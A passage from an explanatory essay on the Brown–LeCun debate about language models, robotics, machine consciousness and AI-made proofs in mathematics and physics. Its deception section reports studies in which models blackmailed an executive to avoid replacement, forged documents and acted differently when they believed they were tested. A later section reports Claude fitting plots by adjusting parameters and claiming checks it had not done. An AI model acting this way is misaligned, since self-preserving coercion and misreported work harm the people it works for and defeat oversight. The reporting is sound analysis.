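or about 2 megabytes. The Decoder gives 20 megabytes a second, which would make the child's total about ten times larger than the one it reports, so the extra zero is probably a slip. From this stream the child learns that objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight, while a model with as many bytes of text cannot clear a table.

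However, the same number of bytes can carry different amounts of information. One moment of vision looks much like the next, whereas people write text to convey something new. Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any visual input. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about as much as sixty four-year-olds have seen in total, so LeCun's own kind of system is also far from learning like a child.

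Brown replied that a learner's sample efficiency, meaning how little data it needs, matters less than the ability it ends up with. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes about a year, but nobody concludes that the cat is more intelligent. He made the same point with his chess comparison.

That reply works well where a system can practice many times quickly. A chess program can generate millions of games, and a mathematical model can attempt millions of problems whose answers a computer can check. But a million attempts at loading a dishwasher, at a minute each, would take one robot almost two years. A company can shorten this with a thousand robots or a simulation, so the obstacle is cost. The reply works less well for fundamental physics. Einstein had a handful of relevant observations, and no laboratory can produce a million new ones on request. A model would have to learn from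 plentiful text how to reason and then infer a great deal from very little data, so sample efficiency would matter again in the field where Brown most wants discoveries.

### Robots in 2026

LeCun offered a concrete test. An LLM, he said, will never be able to clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher. He was no milder in April 2026, when he told an audience that language systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). (The university has no connection with Adam Brown.)

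By then Brown's employer was working on a project that would prove him wrong if it succeeded. In *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, Rogers describes the company's effort to put Gemini inside humanoid robots of different makes. A household robot would have to be very reliable to be useful, because one that handled each item correctly 95% of the time would clear a table of 20 items without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

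Google trained its earlier Gemini Robotics models on images and robot movements as well as text, and LeCun could fairly say that Google was conceding the need for more than language. But Google built those models on Gemini, and if later versions of them learned to load a dishwasher, LeCun would find it hard to go on calling LLMs a dead end.

So far, events fit LeCun's view that physical skill is harder for machines than mathematics. Models got full marks at the Olympiad in July 2026, while in September Google DeepMind was still testing whether Gemini could cope in the real world. That delay does not justify LeCun's "never", but Brown's reply about final ability is not very convincing for physical skill until a robot has that ability.

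### Deception and the jet engine

Levin also asked whether AI would bring doomsday or a renaissance. LeCun chose a renaissance, and Brown said that was "most likely". But Brown thought a more powerful technology deserves more concern, and that developers need to train models carefully so that they obey commands.

He was worried about "agentic misalignment", in which a model that can act on its own pursues its own goals and deceives people. The phrase is the title of a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic. They gave sixteen models from several companies, including Google, control of email accounts at invented firms. In one scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive backed down. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things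 made blackmail rarer but did not end it.

Lynch and colleagues said they knew of no such case in real use. They wrote the scenarios to leave the model few other ways of protecting its position, and they put the compromising emails where it was unlikely to miss them. That placement may have acted as a cue. The study shows that models can behave this way under pressure, but it does not estimate how often they would.

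According to Thoughtful Technologist, Brown also mentioned forged documents and messages that a model left for its future self. Those details match Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, which describes what outside testers saw in an early version. The report adds that the attempts would probably not have worked, and that Anthropic had largely corrected the behaviour before release.

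LeCun compared AI safety to the reliability of turbojets, a hard problem that engineers solved by good design. He thinks LLMs pose no existential threat because they cannot really plan. For more capable systems, he proposes built-in objectives and guardrails. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action. It would score each result against its objectives, with a very large penalty for breaking a guardrail, and choose the action with the best score.

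The comparison has a weakness, since a jet engine does not change how it runs when engineers are testing it. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. Guardrails that apply to every action would help, but somebody would have to define deception precisely enough for a machine to measure it. LeCun is also calm about present models because he has a low opinion of their abilities, a reason that would no longer hold if Brown is right about how well they reason.

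LeCun is more afraid of a few companies controlling the systems through which people get their information, and he wants open models to prevent it. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused firms such as Anthropic of lobbying "to essentially make open source illegal". He compared blocking LLMs over safety concerns to the historical resistance to the printing press.

Brown's hope for a renaissance is not a position on regulating or slowing AI. The organisers' announcement for the debate, Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies*, calls him "a vocal advocate for progress" in AI agents, but this refers to the agents' potential for scientific discovery.

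### Conscious machines by 2036

LeCun said present models are "absolutely not" conscious, and Brown said they are "probably not". In a discussion that included David Chalmers, a philosopher in the audience, Brown predicted that AI could become conscious by about 2036 if progress continues at its current pace. He thinks consciousness results from the way a system processes information, whether the system is made of carbon or silicon. LeCun considered the question less important than Brown did. He expects future machines to have emotions in the sense that they will anticipate whether an outcome is good or bad for their goals.

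Brown's date for machine consciousness is much less well supported than his claims about mathematics. Test scores measure what a model can do, so rising scores support a date only if the right abilities bring consciousness with them. Philosophers who think that consciousness requires a living body reject that assumption, and for them no amount of progress by models running on silicon chips supports any date. Brown also said that current theories of consciousness "all kind of suck" and asked for "extreme humility", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast to within a few years.

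His more useful suggestion was to treat neural networks as a "model organism for intelligence", as biologists use fruit flies. Researchers could separately study abilities that always occur together in people, and perhaps learn which of them consciousness depends on. They would have to look inside the network to do so, because Claude's own statements about whether it feels anything would be weak evidence. The addition circuit showed that its fluent account of how it had added two numbers was false.

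## 2026: machine proofs, and physics without new experiments

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, a competitor of Brown's employer, announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Brown spoke at the Perimeter Institute two weeks later. According to Video Highlight, he called the result a milestone and expected more to follow.

### The unit distance conjecture

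In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are $1/\sqrt{65}$ apart, then two points that differ by $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up are one unit apart whenever $a^2+b^2=65$. Since $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, each point away from the edge has 16 partners, which makes about $8n$ pairs. Numbers with more such decompositions do better still, and the total grows as

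$$n^{1+C/\ln\ln n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The factor $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit and eventually exceeds the corresponding factor for Erdős's grid.

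The model started from the same grid. Mathematicians can treat its points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, in which each number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one. The numbers form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and reading off a single coordinate of each turns them into points on a flat surface. Some steps in the lattice have size 1 in every coordinate, so they become unit distances on the surface. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. In it the number of points is at most $A^f$ and twice the number of pairs is at least $B^f$, where $B$ is larger than $A$. The number of pairs is therefore at least

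$$\tfrac12\, n^{\ln B/\ln A},$$

and this exponent stays above 1 however large $f$ becomes. The hard part is to find an endless series of number systems for which $A$ and $B$ stay the same. Algebraic number theorists already had one, but they had not expected it to matter for plane geometry.

Brown told Patel that people had perhaps failed to refute the conjecture because they believed it, whereas a model will "waste" time, as a human would see it, trying to disprove something everyone presumes is true. Comments by two mathematicians in the paper by Alon and colleagues support him. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks most of the human effort went into proving the conjecture, even though Erdős had offered 500 dollars for an answer either way. Bloom adds that a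 successful mathematician would also have had to think the old grid worth generalising and know enough number theory to complete the disproof. So the disproof took wide knowledge as well as persistence. In 2024 Patel had wondered why models that had read almost everything made no connections between distant fields, but this disproof made such a connection.

Gowers also tried to estimate how hard the discovery was by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. The first would be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalise the best known construction, and the third to use number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would have needed a longer one. When Gowers first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture rather than disproved it. He was relieved to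 learn of his mistake, because a proof would have required a major new idea. He does not expect that relief to last, and bets that models will soon solve problems that nobody can explain away as easier than they looked.

### Proofs that nobody understands

The mathematician Terence Tao has warned of "proof indigestion", in which machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb the ideas in them. Brown described the extreme case to Patel, in which a billion lines of Lean certify a theorem but give no insight into why it holds. He considers this possible but unlikely, because he expects models to be superhuman at explaining as well as proving. A model could keep reworking a difficult proof until people could follow it.

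His main evidence was an Erdős problem that a model had solved a few months earlier in ordinary mathematical language. He said human mathematicians had then used the model's idea to prove new theorems. Brown did not name the problem. The closest match is number 1196 on Bloom's website, though he may have meant another. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it and how they used its method.

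A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member $a$ of such a set is at least $x$, then the sum

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{a \ln a}$$

can exceed 1 only by an amount that vanishes as $x$ grows. The best earlier result allowed a sum of about 1.399.

The model's proof starts from a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime power. Starting from 12, it divides by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities $\ln 2/\ln 12$, $\ln 2/\ln 12$ and $\ln 3/\ln 12$, or 28%, 28% and 44%. Each number in the resulting chain divides all the earlier ones, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The process can also run in reverse, upwards from 1, and it then passes through a large number $a$ with a probability close to $1/(a \ln a)$. The probabilities for the members of a primitive set therefore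 cannot add up to more than 1, and the conjecture follows.

This is a human-sized idea, as Brown said, and it seems that nobody had used it since Erdős first studied such sums in 1935. Alexeev and colleagues, including Tao, used it to prove several other conjectures and to shorten an earlier proof by one of the group. Brown's account gives people too much credit for this later work, because GPT-5.4 Pro also proved one of these conjectures on its own and helped with others. The human authors wrote and checked the final versions.

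With the unit distance conjecture, people did much of the explaining. Alon and colleagues found the model's argument valid but needlessly subtle, and they simplified it by using one prime number instead of many. Both cases support Brown's claim that models can have ideas people understand, but they are weaker evidence that models explain those ideas better than people do.

### The autumn proofs

AI solved a more famous problem within months. In late August, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Later in the autumn, OpenAI released preprints containing a vast number of new results from an internal model, according to Not Even Wrong, the blog of the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. In November,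 Woit mentioned in passing that mathematicians were using Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

Lean can determine whether such proofs are right, but a reader still needs an explanation. On that point, the evidence from the autumn is less favorable to Brown. In *Yang-Mills Exists*, the former particle theorist who writes the blog 4 gravitons complains that OpenAI's AI-written papers have been "pretty poorly written" and would need heavy editing if a person had produced them.

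Tao divides solving a problem into three steps: producing a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means working out which of its ideas are useful elsewhere. Woit grants, in a comment under the Not Even Wrong post *Some Notes on AI*, that AI is getting very good at the first two, but he questions whether it can do the third, which may be the most important. Problem 1196 partly answers this in Brown's favour, because GPT-5.4 Pro helped mathematicians apply its own idea to other conjectures.

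### A tree of theories

Brown said in 2024 that physics has no quick verifier, because a theory in physics also has to be true of the world. In July 2026 Patel asked how far a model could get without new experiments. Brown answered by comparing research to a tree. At each fork a physicist chooses which fact to treat as fundamental or which old belief to drop, such as the belief that distant events have a definite order in time. One person can follow only a few branches, but many models could follow all of them at once if the tree isn't too big.

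If a theory depends on 4 choices with 3 options each, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible theories, and 81 models could each test one. With 20 choices and 10 options each, there are $10^{20}$, and a million models testing one theory per second each would need about three million years to test them all.

Early tests greatly reduce the number of theories to examine. If a test after every choice ruled out nine of the ten options, the models would have to examine only 200 options. If two options survived each time, about a million theories would be left at the end. Physicists rule out options mainly by doing experiments or by checking whether a theory is mathematically consistent and agrees with established physics where it should. Brown thinks that fields differ both in how fast the options multiply and in how much experiment they need.

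General relativity is the extreme case of a theory reached almost entirely by thought. Brown said Einstein needed little more than the equivalence principle and a law of nature that keeps the speed of light finite, and that physicists "got very, very lucky" that so much followed. Einstein still made a mistake before the theory was complete, when he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by the same amount as in Newton's physics. The finished theory gave twice that amount. He found the mistake through mathematics, while clouds and the First World War kept astronomers from measuring the effect. In 1919 a British eclipse expedition confirmed the larger figure, which convinced most physicists.

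String theory, an attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, relies on the same kind of luck. Testing it directly would take a particle collider the size of a galaxy, so its supporters depend on consistency. If only one theory of quantum gravity is consistent, they may be able to find it by thought. If infinitely many are, Brown said, they will never find the right one that way, and extra models would not help. In condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, by contrast, physicists often have to do an experiment to find out which theory is correct.

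The tree also depends on somebody being able to list the options. If the right option is missing, a thousand models could search every listed branch without finding it. In 1907, very few physicists would have listed the possibility that a person sitting in a chair is not moving in a straight line.

### What models have done in physics

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz tried to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation with much less branching, using only text prompts. Anthropic published his account. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations give nonsense at one point in its distribution, and Claude's task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an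 answer he could check.

Every leading model failed when Schwartz asked for the whole paper in a single prompt. Working from a plan of 102 smaller tasks, Claude produced a 20-page draft in three days. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree with a simulation, dropped one source of uncertainty as too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to confirm the source of the error, which Claude then corrected after one prompt. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

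The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz thinks it would have taken three to five months without AI, which would mean Claude made the work roughly six to eleven times faster. But this was only possible because an expert could recognise when the work was going wrong, and Claude repeatedly reported that it had verified results when it had not.

By autumn, models could do some work of this kind with less guidance. Anthropic spent about 1,000 dollars to have its Claude Science system carry out a nine-loop calculation, a very precise approximation in particle physics that the blog 4 gravitons had set as a challenge. Anthropic also paid the blog's author to write about it. The method was already clearly laid out, and another group got most of the answer at about the same time with far less help from AI. On a less routine problem, the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig called GPT-6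 Astra "essential to this result", according to *AI and Chiral Fermions* on Not Even Wrong. Craig, who was visiting OpenAI, had proposed a strategy for describing a certain type of particle on a grid of points. The proof then went through several rounds between the model, Craig and outside experts.

The strongest result came on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists had used them successfully for decades with approximations, but nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. OpenAI first gave the proof to a group of physicists around the Nobel laureate David Gross. Critics objected to the secrecy, and in November the group released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment, according to Not Even Wrong. Lean checks the reasoning, but as 4 gravitons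 points out, a physicist must judge whether the object in the proof is the theory that physicists use.

The Yang–Mills proof is impressive in a limited way for Brown's argument. It gave a firmer mathematical basis to a theory that experiments had already confirmed. It didn't involve finding a new theory or choosing between rival ones, so whether models can do what Einstein did remains an open question.

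### Who chooses the questions?

Matthew Ginsberg, who also works at Google DeepMind, disagrees that models will take over physics. Speaking in a personal capacity at a physics conference in March 2026, he argued that asking questions is the essence of good physics and is still entirely human work. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) also reports his claim that language models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists give a different one.

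The claim about consensus looked wrong two months later, when a model refuted a conjecture that nearly every expert believed. Ginsberg's point about asking questions has held up better, because OpenAI picked that problem from a list of Erdős's questions, Schwartz picked the C-parameter, and Craig proposed the strategy for the grid. Schwartz, who is far more optimistic about AI, agrees that models lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and Brown has named the same weakness in his comparison with chess. Both Ginsberg and Schwartz expect that models may learn to ask good questions within ten years.

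Woit is more worried about the state of physics itself. Not Even Wrong describes fundamental theory as long stuck, with much of its research devoted to less and less relevant calculations. Woit expects models to do these better than people soon, which would add papers without adding understanding. Formal checking is little help outside mathematical physics, and the Not Even Wrong post *Theoretical Physics Slop* adds that the field has no mechanism for filtering out bad work. Models might help as referees, since GPT caught some of Claude's errors for Schwartz, but catching errors in a calculation does not show that it was worth doing.

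4 gravitons doubts that better technical skill will solve quantum gravity, because physicists disagree about which unwelcome consequences to accept. 4 gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* also predicts no "obviously successful" new fundamental theory in the foreseeable future, because a deeper theory would matter only at energies far beyond present technology. An "obviously successful" theory here is one that engineers have to use, as they use general relativity for satellite navigation. A reader replied that a theory which predicted the constants of particle physics would still be an intellectual revolution. That is a fair defense of Brown's view, since physicists accepted general relativity long before anyone built a navigation satellite.

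The same author later gave a better reason for hope. Critics of string theory and its rivals raise mathematical objections, such as that a given theory can't produce a world like ours. 4 gravitons suggests that if physicists could state the axioms of these theories in Lean, a model might prove one side right. In Brown's picture, that would rule out whole branches without an experiment, though the surviving theory would still need one.

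### From joint work to an "AI Einstein"

At the Perimeter Institute, Brown forecast a "collaborative renaissance" in which human experts and AI would soon answer many old questions in mathematics and physics together. Video Highlight reports that he gave an example of this "centaur" research, in which mathematicians found a model's insights valuable enough to build a joint paper on them. He acknowledged that models still showed little initiative and learned slowly, and that progress might stall. The experience of Schwartz and Craig fits his forecast of joint work well, but the solo proofs suggest that this period could be short in mathematics.

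Brown was less sure about what comes afterwards. If somebody can build one "AI Einstein", he said, there could soon be billions of superhuman AI scientists, because developers can copy a trained model and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling fast. So far, more papers have not brought a matching gain in physics. Woit noted on his blog, Not Even Wrong, in the autumn that language models had clearly raised the monthly number of preprints in high-energy theory, but he had heard of few significant new results among them.

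An AI Einstein would presumably have better judgement than the models behind those preprints, and the benefit of copying it would then depend on the field. A billion copies would be far more than a tree of 81 theories needs. In a tree of $10^{20}$, each copy would have a hundred billion theories to examine, and in condensed matter physics the copies would often have to wait for laboratory experiments to find out which one was right.
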